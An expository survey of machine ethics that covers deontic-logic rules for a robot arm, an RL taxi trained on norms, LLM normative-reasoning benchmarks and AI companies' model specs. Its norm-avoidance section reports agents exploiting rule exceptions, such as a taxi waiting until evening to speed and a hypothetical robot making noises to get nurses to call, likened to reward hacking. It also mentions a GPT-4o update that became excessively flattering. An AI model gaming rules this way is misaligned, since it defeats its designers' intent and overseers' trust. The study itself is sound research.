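Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, wrote a small code in defeasible deontic logic for a simulated robot arm. The arm pushes a nine-centimetre cube across a grid of nine cells, and the centre cell is off limits unless a sign is green. The code includes these rules:

- cube ⇒ Ob ¬centre: keep the cube out of the centre cell.
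- green ⇒ Pe centre: if the sign is green, the cube may enter the centre cell. This rule is superior to the first.
- yellow ⇒ Ob checkpoint: if the sign is yellow, take the cube to a checkpoint cell.
- cube ⇒ Ob ¬centre ⊗ exit: keep the cube out of the centre cell or, failing that, move it out.

The symbol ⊗ introduces a duty that takes effect once the robot has violated the preceding duty, so a single rule can contain a contrary-to-duty norm.

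When the cube reaches a checkpoint, the sign turns green if the cube has stayed out of the centre and red otherwise. To stop the cube at a red sign, the code deliberately includes two conflicting rules, one that requires the cube to be in the centre and one that forbids it. Neither rule outranks the other, so the logic treats both entering and staying out as permitted. A further rule forbids all movement when both are permitted.

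The verdicts enter while the arm is planning:

1. A world model, which is a neural network that predicts the results of actions, predicts what each possible push would do.
2. A small trained program called a probe reads the cube's position from the prediction.
3. The planner discards any push that would put the cube somewhere forbidden.
4. From the remaining plans, each up to three pushes long, it takes the first that reaches the goal, or else the one that brings the cube closest.
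5. The arm makes only the first push of the plan, then plans again.

Waldner and colleagues compared this agent with one that ignores the rules and one that applies a penalty for breaking them. The third agent treats each predicted violation as if it left the cube 6.7 centimetres (half the width of a cell) further from the goal. Each agent made 400 runs.

| What the agent does with predicted violations | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that kept to the centre-cell rule |
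|---|---|---|
| ignores them | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| puts a price on them | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| discards them | 66.2% | 65.5% |

In the last row, the robot loses a third of its successes, mostly because it sometimes breaks the rule, gets a red sign at the checkpoint and has to stop. When Waldner and colleagues made the planner keep the cube an extra four centimetres away from forbidden cells, compliance with the whole code rose from 64.7% to 88.7%, and successes also rose.

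The agent that discarded forbidden pushes still broke the rule in a third of its runs, mainly because its predictions were wrong. When it used the simulator's true positions instead, with the same rules and planner, it complied in 93% of runs. The predicted positions were off by 3.1 centimetres on average, but the worst 1% were off by at least 19 centimetres, more than the width of a cell. These errors also caused false alarms. The rule about leaving the centre took effect 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre.

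The logic itself performed well. A verdict took 16.6 milliseconds, while planning each push took 12.5 seconds. The program also logs the rule and facts behind each verdict, so an investigator can tell a perception error from a mistake in the rules.

The rules can change during a run. In a second experiment, the sign reverted to white after three steps and a new rule required the cube to return to its starting cell. In 152 of the 400 runs, the cube was in the centre at that moment, usually because a green sign had just allowed it in. Under the rule about leaving the centre, it was out by the next step in 114 of those 152 runs. The cube returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 runs.

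### What counts as being in the centre?

"Keep the cube out of the centre cell" seems as clear as a rule can be, but an engineer still has to decide what it means for a cube to be in a cell. The rule could apply to the cube's midpoint or to every part of it, and it could apply throughout a push or only when the cube is at rest. Waldner and colleagues scored the same 400 runs of the agent that discards forbidden pushes under each reading:

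| | Midpoint only | Any part of the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout the push | 94.8% | 65.5% |
| Only at rest | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The robot's behaviour is identical in all four cells, yet its measured compliance varies by 32 percentage points. A claim that a robot "complies with its code 98% of the time" therefore means little without a statement of how compliance was measured. Waldner and colleagues recommend that drafters specify the intended measurement for each rule. For the ward rule about entering rooms at night, the hospital would have to decide whether a robot that reaches one arm through the doorway has entered.

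### Violations ranked above reward

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) uses verdicts to train a simulated taxi with prohibitions such as "no speeding" and "no stopping on the road". The taxi is a reinforcement learning agent, which tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns which actions bring the highest rewards.

Exceptions to these norms come from models called avatars, each representing an interested party. The taxi company's avatar might supply the argument that a taxi may stop on the road to pick up a customer, and the police avatar might supply the counterargument that there is free parking nearby. The training program evaluates the arguments with grounded semantics. If the norm still applies after this evaluation and the taxi has broken it, the program reports a violation to the taxi.

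For each action, the taxi learns separate estimates of future reward and future violations. It first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and then chooses the one with the highest expected reward. In Alcaraz's example, a customer is waiting by a city road with a speed limit of 50 km/h and a car park nearby:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
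| drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on to the car park at 50 km/h. A simpler design would subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, but Alcaraz points out that if rewards have no upper limit, a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty. The robot arm that was penalised for violations shows the effect of a low penalty, since it broke the centre-cell rule in more than half its runs.

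Alcaraz tested the taxi on a 100-cell grid with three norms. After two million learning steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi earned a reward of 77; the most it could earn without a violation was 79. In another version of the task, it earned the maximum of 140.5 and violated no norms.

Training the taxi in advance lets the designer remove the avatars before it goes into service, which keeps the parties' reasoning private. But nothing then checks the taxi's choices on the road. Its compliance depends on what it has learned, and it cannot follow a new norm without further training. Alcaraz did train one version to accept a limited kind of change, in which a human operator cancels an exception to the speed limit and the taxi must obey the limit.

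Putting violations strictly first can also be too rigid. Learned estimates are never exact, so the taxi might reject an excellent action because its estimate is worse by a thousandth of a violation. Alcaraz offers a version with a tolerance. With a tolerance of one violation, the taxi took a short cut across the pavement and earned more. The tolerance lets the taxi trade compliance for reward again, within a limit the designer has to choose.

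### Agents that create their own exceptions

In the version of the task where the taxi earned the maximum reward, it did so in a way Alcaraz had not intended. The code allowed a taxi to speed if it had a passenger in the evening, because it was then running late. The taxi learned to wait for evening before finishing the job so it could speed. This violated no norm, but the exception was meant for taxis that were late through no fault of their own.

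Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. It resembles reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designer wanted, but here the agent exploits the exceptions in a code. For example, if the hospital robot R2 is rewarded for entering rooms and may enter them at night when a nurse calls, it might learn to make noises that cause nurses to call.

To discourage norm avoidance, Alcaraz treats the agent as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely. Under the simplest remedy, the agent's first priority is to avoid violations, its second is to avoid using exceptions for which it is responsible, and its third is to maximise reward. A second version also takes into account which goals the agent can reach, and favours a route to the goal that needs no exception. A third allows an exception that arises while the agent is pursuing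 another legitimate goal.

Alcaraz compared these methods on six small test cases. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit if it is late, so it can lengthen its stop to collect more passengers, become late, and then speed. In another, a household may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has taken less than its best share from a common pool. Taking less just to qualify is norm avoidance, but a household might also take less to share with its neighbours.

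| Method | Cases with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|
| maximise reward only | 1 of 6 |
| add responsibility for exceptions | 4 of 6 |
| also prefer routes without exceptions | 5 of 6 |
| also tolerate exceptions from other legitimate goals | 6 of 6 |

The perfect score is limited evidence because each case has only a few states and no randomness, and Alcaraz's own definition of norm avoidance determines which behaviour counts as correct. Alcaraz accepts that readers may disagree about the household that shares its energy, and suggests the second version to those who do. The two more complex methods also require the designer to label the agent's goals in advance.

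### The least weighted violation

Alcaraz's basic taxi counts all violations equally. Engesser and Ciabattoni's agents minimise the total weight of violations instead. Their decision problem has four parts:

- the facts that the agent cannot change, including its beliefs and the norms in force;
- the choices available to it;
- the norms, each with a positive whole number as its weight;
- a test for violation. A norm Obₑ(q | p) is violated if it exists, p is true and q is false, and a norm Foₑ(q | p) is violated if it exists and both p and q are true.

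One can then calculate the total for each choice in two ways. The fact-relative total applies the test to the actual situation. The belief-relative total is the highest total across all situations in which the agent's beliefs are true. A robot can act only on the belief-relative total, while an inspector with full information would use the fact-relative one.

Suppose R2 has two norms about H2's drug:

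- Obₑ(drug | pain), with weight 1: if H2 is in pain, give the drug.
- Foₑ(drug | allergy), with weight 3: if H2 is allergic to the drug, do not give it.

H2 is in pain and is allergic. R2 knows about the pain, but because of an error in the records it believes that H2 has no allergy.

| R2's choice | Total by the facts | Total by R2's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| give the drug | 3 | 0 |
| withhold the drug | 1 | 1 |

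The facts make giving the drug both obligatory and forbidden, and withholding it is the lesser violation. R2's beliefs imply the obligation but not the prohibition, so R2 concludes that giving the drug is permitted and gives it. Its reasoning contains no mistake, and a proof that giving the drug is permissible would be correct but based on a false premise.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two totals agree for every choice if the problem is *local* and *truthful*. A problem is local if it meets two conditions. The norms' conditions must concern only the agent's own beliefs, and the agent must have a settled belief about whether each norm exists and about any required or forbidden outcome that is not its own choice. A problem is truthful if the agent has no false beliefs about fixed matters. They also assume that the agent has at least one choice and that every choice is consistent with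 the facts.

To make R2's problem local, the hospital could rewrite its norms:

- If R2 believes that H2 is in pain and has ruled out an allergy, it must give the drug.
- If R2 has not ruled out an allergy, it must not give the drug.

If the records do not mention allergies, R2 must now withhold the drug, which is safer than before. If the records wrongly state that H2 has no allergy, R2 still gives the drug. The rewritten code requires only that R2 rule out an allergy, which it has done, though wrongly. Giving the drug therefore violates nothing even by the facts, and the two totals agree.

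Agreement between the totals can therefore be a poor sign of safety. Norms about beliefs are useful for guiding R2, but a hospital that wants to detect harm should keep the original norm about allergies for its inspectors. Even after the rewriting, the totals can disagree if R2 has a false belief about the code itself, such as when it has missed an update and believes that one of its norms no longer exists.

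Local problems also have a computational advantage. A program can quickly translate them into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation task. The input is a set of hard constraints, which every solution must satisfy, and soft constraints with weights. The solver looks for the solution that breaks soft constraints with the lowest total weight. For R2's rewritten norms and the false record, the translation is:

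- Hard: the first norm is violated exactly when R2 withholds the drug.
- Hard: the second norm is not violated.
- Soft, weight 1: the first norm is not violated.
- Soft, weight 3: the second norm is not violated.

The solver chooses to give the drug, with a penalty of zero. The translation always finds the best choices according to the agent's beliefs, and if the problem is truthful, these are also the best according to the facts. MaxSAT is hard in the worst case, but good solvers exist. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation, so it is unknown how well it would handle a long code.

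Contrary-to-duty norms do not need carefully chosen weights when considered alone. If R2 has missed a dose and must then alert a nurse, failing to alert the nurse always adds to the total. For other conflicts, the weights set a trade-off. With weights of 3 and 1, one violation of the allergy norm counts as much as three violations of the pain norm, and someone at the hospital has to justify that ratio. Rules were appealing partly because nobody would have to set such ratios.

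### Working out the consequences of an act

A code such as J tells R1 to end H1's life support without representing what will happen as a result. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, object to programs that store moral verdicts about particular acts in this way. They want the program to derive the verdict from a description of the situation, and they divide the work among four sets of rules in answer set programming:

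- The *action model* works out what happens after each act.
- The *causal model* works out which later events are consequences of the act.
- The *model of the Good* assesses events as good or bad, using a list of rights or values. It can also weigh them, for example by the number of people involved.
- The *model of the Right* uses these results to classify acts as permissible or impermissible.

The program's verdict is a set of permissible acts. Berreby and colleagues leave open what the agent does with this set. The agent can also use the program to judge other agents.

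Because the parts are separate, a programmer can replace the model of the Right and keep the rest to compare a utilitarian theory with a duty-based one on the same case. A strict duty-based theory might not use the model of the Good at all. The separation would also improve on code J, because the transplants would be events that require both an available organ and a patient who still needs it. If all five patients had received organs elsewhere, the transplants would not occur, and the program would have nothing good to weigh against H1's death.

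The action model uses a version of the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about change. It has rules for which events start or end each condition, and a general rule that a condition continues until an event ends it. The general rule addresses the *frame problem*, the problem of representing what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unaffected fact. For example, when R2 delivers a drug, the program can infer that H1 is still on life support, although no rule about deliveries mentions H1.

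The inference is only as reliable as the list of events. Suppose the programmer forgot to list the life-support battery running down. The program will infer that the machine is still working at six in the morning, and it may prove that R1 is permitted to stay away all night. The proof is valid, but H1 dies. Nobody can list everything that might affect a patient, and a longer list gives the program more to consider before each act. A learned world model like the robot arm's does not need such a list, but it can make large errors, and a proof about the rules will not reveal them.

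Answer set programming has remained in use for this kind of work. Waldner and colleagues, for instance, run their defeasible rules in it.

### Testing a code in several logics

Each system described so far has one fixed way of reasoning about norms. LogiKEy, a framework that Benzmüller and colleagues presented in 2019, has three layers: the logics, the codes written in them, and the applications. A designer who gets a bad result in an application can revise the code, or keep the code and replace the logic.

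LogiKEy defines each logic inside a single proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, by specifying what its formulas mean. The full definition of system E, the weakest of the logics that rank possible worlds, takes about thirty lines. The proof assistant's existing tools then work for the new logic. Theorem provers search for proofs, and model finders search for counterexamples or for situations in which all the norms hold.

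Benzmüller and colleagues tested an example based on the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law:

1. Personal data must be processed lawfully.
2. If someone has processed data unlawfully, they must erase it.
3. If the data has been processed lawfully, they must keep it. (This norm comes from a contract with the customer.)
4. Someone has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

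This has the same structure as Chisholm's puzzle. When the statements were written in standard deontic logic, the model finder found no situation in which all four hold, and a prover derived a contradiction within milliseconds. Since everything follows from a contradiction, the tools could also prove an obligation to kill a person named Mary. The same norms cause no such problem in system E.

A hospital could use the same method to find out whether an alarming result comes from its code of conduct or from the logic, and which norms cause a conflict. Benzmüller and colleagues also mention a larger test, which formalised the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument for a basic moral principle and needed a more expressive logic than the data protection example.

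The drawback of this flexibility is that higher-order logic is undecidable, so no program can settle every question in it. Many simpler logics stay decidable after the translation, and the tools handle them well. Even so, LogiKEy seems better suited to examining a code before deployment than to checking each of a robot's movements. Parent and Benzmüller's later work on system E and its stronger relatives uses the same approach.

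### Norms first, then values

A consistent code often leaves several acts open. If R2 may give the drug by mouth or by drip, the norms do not determine which it should choose. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, propose a division of labour for such cases. Norms determine which acts are acceptable, and values determine which acceptable act is best. In a situation s, the agent chooses the act a that maximises

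v(s, a), subject to a being acceptable in s,

where v measures how well an act promotes the agent's values. If there are several values, such as comfort and speed, the agent first needs a way to combine them into one score. The proposal is a conceptual sketch that Sileno and Zurek have not tested, but it describes fairly well what the robot arm and the taxi already do. The arm discards forbidden pushes and then minimises distance, and the taxi minimises violations and then maximises reward.

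The designer still has to choose a closing rule. Sileno and Zurek allow an act to count as acceptable if it is not forbidden, or only if it is expressly permitted or obligatory. Under either rule, a machine can neglect an obligation. Suppose R2 must deliver a drug now and is also permitted to recharge. Both acts are acceptable, so R2 might recharge because that scores higher. To prevent this, the code has to forbid whatever is incompatible with an obligatory act.

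The norms can also leave the agent with no acceptable act. If codes J and O* are both in force, R1 must both end H1's life support and keep her on it. Sileno and Zurek use the agent's values to help decide which norm to set aside. This lets R1 act, but R1 then uses its values for more than choosing among acceptable acts. If R1 values only the number of lives saved, it will set aside O* and end the life support. A hospital that wants O* to prevail must rank it above J before the conflict arises.

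## Can codes in ordinary language be turned into norms a machine can apply?

The robot arm and the taxi worked from rules that researchers had already put into a formal language. Professional bodies, hospitals and companies write their codes in prose, so either a person has to translate the prose or the machine has to read it directly.

### Translating one clause

*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues, 2020) quotes the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for people who work in computing. Under one clause, computing professionals who want to act responsibly "should reflect upon the wider impacts of their work, consistently supporting the public good". Suppose a hospital wants to apply this clause to the team that maintains robot R2's software.

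The translator first has to decide who has the duty. The ACM addresses its code to computing professionals, including students, instructors and anyone who uses computing "in an impactful way". R2 is not among them. The University of Oxford, in a 2016 guide to professional codes, points out that these usually cover the behaviour of professionals and the effects of their products, on the assumption that professionals control what they make. Autonomous machines add their own behaviour as a third subject. A duty for developer d begins with Ob_d, while a duty for R2 would begin with Ob₂ and would need a robot action that corresponds to reflecting. The duty could also fall on the team as a whole. One member could then reflect for everybody, but if nobody did, it would be unclear who had broken the rule.

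The word "should" has at least three readings here:

- *Duty*: Ob_d reflect. A developer who doesn't reflect violates the code.
- *Necessary condition*: responsible → reflect. Nobody acts responsibly without reflecting. This is not a norm by itself, but if it holds in every acceptable world, it yields the duty to reflect when combined with a separate duty to act responsibly.
- *Advice*: reflecting is better than not reflecting, but leaving it out violates nothing.

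None of the three deontic operators expresses advice. Ob is too strong, and Pe is too weak because it does not favour reflecting over not reflecting. A translator could store advice as a preference among permitted acts, as in Sileno and Zurek's proposal to use values to choose among the acts that norms allow. The wording alone does not settle whether a provision is advice or an obligation, since professional codes, as Gogoll and colleagues observe, mix voluntary commitments with binding obligations that carry penalties.

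Other words in the clause need a decision too:

| Words | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| "reflect" | think about the effects | write the effects down so that others can check them |
| "wider impacts" | effects on anyone in the hospital | effects on society, including jobs and costs |
| "consistently" | on every occasion | by the same standard each time |
| "supporting the public good" | a second duty, to release only what benefits the public | the spirit in which to reflect |

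The clause states no exceptions, but some must apply. Nobody expects a developer to consider wider impacts when correcting a spelling mistake, or to stop to consider them while a fault is making R2 give double doses.

One possible translation uses three defeasible rules:

1. patient-update ⇒ Ob_d assess: before releasing an update that affects patients, the developer in charge must file a written assessment of its effects.
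2. patient-update, emergency ⇒ Pe_d ¬assess: if the update repairs a fault that is endangering a patient, she may release it without one. This rule is superior to the first.
3. released, ¬assess ⇒ Ob_d assess-late: if she has released an update without an assessment, she must file one within a day.

A program can apply these rules, but they contain many decisions that the ACM never made. They leave out the public good, and a developer can comply by filing a form completed without thought. Another translator could derive quite different rules from the same clause, and a theorem prover could not determine which version was more faithful to it. The ACM might reject both, since it describes its code as "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems".

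### The objection that ethics does not fit into rules

Some philosophers think this difficulty is permanent. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, a person of good judgement sees what a situation calls for, and any finite list of rules will eventually give a verdict that she recognises as wrong. Adding an exception fixes that case, but the longer list will still fail in others.

Gogoll and colleagues make a related argument about codes for software engineers. They cite a review in which 73 of 84 ethical guidelines for AI included transparency, but agreement on values doesn't settle what to do in a particular case, because the values are "underdetermined". A design may be able to improve both privacy and transparency up to a point, after which more of one means less of the other. A code that only lists both values doesn't help an engineer choose among the remaining trade-offs. Gogoll and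 colleagues compare an app that tracks athletes to enforce doping rules with one that helps holidaymakers find their way. The same two values apply to both apps, but many people would accept a loss of privacy in the first that would appal them in the second.

Gogoll and colleagues think engineers respond to such codes in unhelpful ways. Engineers may pick whichever value justifies the cheapest design, lose interest in the code, check the product only when it is finished, or rely on gut feeling. Some experimental evidence supports the charge that codes give little guidance. Gogoll and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which telling participants to consider the ACM code had no observed effect on their decisions, compared with a control group. But they regard the evidence on effectiveness as unsettled and base their own case on the conceptual argument.

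That argument is convincing about codes that consist of broad values. The ACM clause needed so many additions before a program could use it that most of the resulting norm came from the additions. The argument is less convincing about codes in general. Gogoll and colleagues themselves note that instructions can be more precise where the field of activity is more precisely defined, and contrast medical ethics with codes for public relations.

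Bringsjord and colleagues rely on this point. Their hospital code would come with an ontology, a list of the kinds of things and actions a robot can encounter there. R2 needs to know whether its corridor camera may store pictures of patients, but it doesn't need a general theory of privacy. Gogoll and colleagues discuss a similar care robot, and in their account society, company managers and the product team have settled most of the larger questions before a developer starts work. A narrow code can record those decisions.

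Even a narrow code leaves some situations uncovered. If a visitor collapses in front of R2 and all its rules concern patients, R2 needs either a good closing rule or a person to call. The Aristotelian objection still has some force here, because someone has to recognise that the drafters did not have this situation in mind.

Formalising a code also helps find its gaps. Members of a committee can all vote for "the public good" while disagreeing about what it requires, and they may discover this only when a translator asks which updates need an assessment. This makes formalising worthwhile even if the formulas never run on a robot. But a rule can look more settled once it is written in symbols, so the hospital should record which decisions came from the code and which from the translator.

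Gogoll and colleagues propose that development teams deliberate in a structured way instead of relying on codes. The team first identifies the values at stake, then tests them by asking, for example, whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and finally applies the result to the product. This seems compatible with formal norms, since the team could write its conclusions as rules, as long as it deliberated again when the product or its setting changed.

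### Machines that read the code themselves

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that machines were "unable to work directly with natural language" and would remain so for the foreseeable future. One could not give a robot Asimov's three laws and tell it to obey them. For this reason, they translated codes into logic before a robot used them.

Language models have removed that barrier. A model given the ACM clause and a description of an update will produce a sensible answer without anyone having defined "wider impacts". The answer does not come with the proof that Bringsjord and colleagues wanted, so one has to test how well models reason about norms.

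*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a benchmark from October 2025, tested five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Phi-4. Its problems fall into two groups. The first contains 640 one-step inferences, such as from "you are not permitted to litter" to "it is mandatory not to litter". The second has 480 syllogisms, which combine a general norm with a fact about a person. For comparison, the researchers built matching problems about what is certain or possible. GPT-4o did best overall on the norms:

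| GPT-4o's accuracy | Problem alone | With solved examples | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-step inferences about norms | 84.2% | 97.0% | 85.3% |
| one-step inferences about certainty | 93.8% | 92.3% | 91.7% |
| syllogisms about norms | 78.3% | 92.3% | 85.9% |
| syllogisms about certainty | 62.9% | 84.0% | 76.9% |

The solved examples included one for each pattern of inference, so the improvement may partly reflect matching a problem to its template.

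Most of the models did poorly on the step from obligation to permission, which is axiom D. They usually accepted the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory", so their answers were inconsistent. The wording of the problems partly explains these results. In one problem, the models had to decide whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". GPT-4o answered that it does not, because "can choose to" suggests that the act is optional. Many English speakers would agree. The answer is an error only if one reads "can choose to" as Pe. A human translator of a hospital code could easily make the opposite mistake and record an optional act as merely permitted.

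The models also had trouble with arguments like "First-year students must submit assignments, and Mia is not a first-year student, so she need not submit them." The conclusion doesn't follow, because another rule might require her to submit them. Similarly, the law might give R1 a duty that its codes leave out, so a robot that works from prose would need information about whether its code is complete.

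Accuracy depended on the content of the problems as well as their form. On one-step problems, GPT-4o scored 94% when the content agreed with common sense, 87% when it used made-up words, and 72% when it contradicted common sense, as in problems with the premise that nobody is obliged to care for their children. A model is therefore more likely to misapply a code whose rules are unusual. That might protect patients from code J, but it would be a nuisance in a hospital with good reasons for a surprising rule.

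### When "should" becomes "must"

A model that translates a code also has to distinguish duties from advice. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested whether models do this by meaning or by the presence of certain words. They took 445 sentences about duties and 445 everyday sentences that express no obligation, added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to", and asked models whether each sentence was deontic, meaning that it concerned obligation.

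Without added words such as "must" or "should", the six models in the main comparison classified at most 4% of the everyday sentences as deontic. With them, the share ranged from 54% for the smallest Llama model to 98% for GPT-4o. "Must" had the strongest effect, at 86% on average, followed closely by "should" at 79%.

Treating a word like "should" as a sign of obligation is partly reasonable, since "You should take an umbrella" does use the language of obligation. When such a word was present, human ratings of everyday sentences rose from 1.9 to 3.3 on a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation). GPT-4o's ratings rose from 0.1 to 4.9, which suggests that it relied almost entirely on the word.

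The models' answers also depend on which question they are asked. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models answered "no" for nearly all the everyday sentences, with or without the added words. Other models still showed the bias. Giving the models two positive and two negative examples and asking for reasons reduced the average share of everyday sentences classified as obligations from 88% to 28%, while the share of real duties classified this way stayed at 95%.

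A model asked only to find the obligations in the ACM clause would therefore probably adopt one reading of "should" without identifying the word as ambiguous. A better question is whether a developer who ignored the clause would have violated the code.

The bias seems to affect how models classify sentences more than how they reason from them. Park and colleagues wrote 110 scenarios in which something prevents a person from meeting an obligation, and asked whether the person still had to comply. Adding words such as "must" made little difference to the answers.

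### A model translates and a prover checks

A third approach combines the two technologies. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, from January 2026, a language model translates a moral argument into logic and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checks it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model receives premises, a conclusion and an explanation that is supposed to connect them. It translates all three into a chosen logic.
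2. The program checks that the formulas are well formed and that the premises don't contradict each other.
3. The prover tries to derive the conclusion.
4. If it fails, the program returns the step that failed, and the model revises the explanation. This can happen up to three times.

The test set had 103 cases, 47 of them typical of bioethics. The researchers used GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model with four logics: first-order logic, standard deontic logic (KD), system E, and Carmo and Jones's logic with two kinds of "ought". GPT-4o with standard deontic logic did best, reaching a valid explanation in 80 of the 103 cases (77.67%).

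A logic has to be easy for the model to write as well as suitable for the argument, which helps explain why the best result came from a logic that fails on Chisholm's puzzle. The two more refined deontic logics led to more malformed formulas. First-order logic led to fewer such errors and did best on common-sense reasoning, but it validated fewer explanations overall.

In one case, a patient severely confused by a fever refuses a simple treatment that would save her life. The premises are that one should respect people's autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The conclusion is that one ought to treat her, because a refusal made without mental competence is not an autonomous decision and so gives no reason against treatment. Most readers would find this argument complete, but the prover could not derive the conclusion from what was stated.

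The model added different premises to complete the proof, depending on the logic. With first-order logic, it added that refusal is normally a reason not to treat, unless the patient lacks mental competence. With standard deontic logic, it added that if the benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treatment has lapsed, one ought to treat. The first premise would be a useful rule in a hospital code, but the second comes close to restating the conclusion.

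A success rate of 78% therefore measures how often the model found sufficient premises, which can still be false or trivial. The method is valuable mainly because it reveals that something was missing. The hospital's managers would still have to decide whether to adopt the premises the model added.

The prover also cannot detect a mistranslation, such as turning "R2 should tell the family" into a duty when the drafters meant it as advice. Someone who knows what the drafters meant has to compare the formulas with the prose.

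All three studies used models released in 2024 or earlier. Much stronger models have come out since, so the error rates probably overstate how often a current model would fail. Phrases such as "can choose to" are still ambiguous with a newer model, and its translations still need to be checked.

### Company behaviour documents as layered codes

AI companies have begun to write prose codes of conduct for their own models. OpenAI introduced the latest version of its code on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Developers around the world now publish such documents, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on how to write them in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*.

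OpenAI's Model Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. This list is open to the criticism that Gogoll and colleagues made of professional codes. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) accepted that its general goals were "too broad to dictate specific actions in complex scenarios". The Spec therefore gives every instruction a level of authority, and the higher level prevails when instructions conflict. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged.

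| Level | Who can override it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| root | no business or user | refusing to help make a bomb |
| developer | the business that deploys the model, explicitly | defaults for the business's own application |
| user | the business or the user, explicitly | limiting and reporting side effects |
| guideline | anyone, even implicitly through context | not swearing |

The swearing example comes from the April 2025 version, where OpenAI (2025) explains that a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline even though the request doesn't mention it. Limiting side effects was a root-level rule until October 2026, when OpenAI moved it to the user level.

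A business can therefore widen what the model may do by lifting any default below the root level. It can also narrow what users may ask for, because its instructions outrank theirs; a hospital, for example, could restrict the model to questions about its wards. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

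Anthropic's code for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution, has a similar structure but relies less on rules. It distinguishes three parties whose instructions count: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on its models, and users. Anthropic can issue supplementary guidelines on subjects like medical advice. These take priority over general helpfulness but must not conflict with the constitution as a whole, so the constitution governs the guidelines much as one tier of institutions governs another.

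*Claude's New Constitution*, a guide for engineers, lists defaults that operators can adjust, including tone, response length, explicit content on suitable platforms and restrictions to one subject. Operators can widen what the model may do by allowing explicit content, or narrow it by limiting the model to programming questions. They cannot lift the "hard constraints". Fortune (2026) reported that one of these forbids meaningful assistance with bioweapons attacks.

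According to The Decoder, rigid rules now apply only to these constraints. For everything else, Anthropic wants its models to understand the reasons and "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". Its argument is close to the Aristotelian one, although the company accepts that rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test. University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* mentions that the document ranks priorities and distinguishes between "strong" and weak duties, which is finer than the choice between Ob and Pe.

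### What formal norms would add and lose

Part of OpenAI's hierarchy is easy to write as defeasible rules:

- *Bomb rule*: ⇒ Ob ¬bomb. No other rule is superior to it.
- *Swearing rule*: ⇒ Ob ¬swear.
- *Pirate rule*: pirate ⇒ Pe swear. This is superior to the swearing rule.
- *Permission from the business*: business allows swearing ⇒ (⇒ Pe swear). This is a meta-rule, and the permission it creates is also superior to the swearing rule.

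No meta-rule lets a business create a permission to help with bombs. A program could therefore compare a business's instructions with the code before deployment and report which would have no effect. It could also name the rule behind each refusal and search for conflicts between rules of equal rank. Levels of authority don't settle those conflicts, and Mowshowitz notes that the five values frequently conflict with each other. The document's worked examples could help with such cases, but he complains that many of the new ones have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so readers learn little from them about the difficult cases.

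Formal rules would also make compliance easier to enforce. Companies mainly use these documents to shape training, as Alcaraz used norms to train the taxi. Anthropic uses its constitution to create training data. Such training can fail to produce the intended behavior. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI's own document prohibited. OpenAI still says its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). A separate checker that applied formal rules to each proposed act would not depend on what the model had learned.

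The losses would be largest at the lower levels. The pirate rule covers pirates, but a user might also ask for a drunken sailor or a scene from a war film. A language model recognises these requests without a rule for each. OpenAI also wants its models to follow both the letter and the spirit of higher-ranking instructions. The new version adds that a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the act or bringing about the result indirectly. The operator "sees to it that" expresses part of this because it concerns results rather than particular movements, but a checker could apply it only if it could predict what the delegate would do.

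Formal norms therefore suit the hard rules best. OpenAI describes its own hard rules as relatively few and mostly prohibitions, so a small set of formal norms might cover them. Applying those norms would still require judgment. A theorem prover could establish that no instruction from a business makes "meaningful assistance" with a bioweapons attack permissible, but a person or model must first decide whether explaining how a particular toxin works would count as meaningful assistance.
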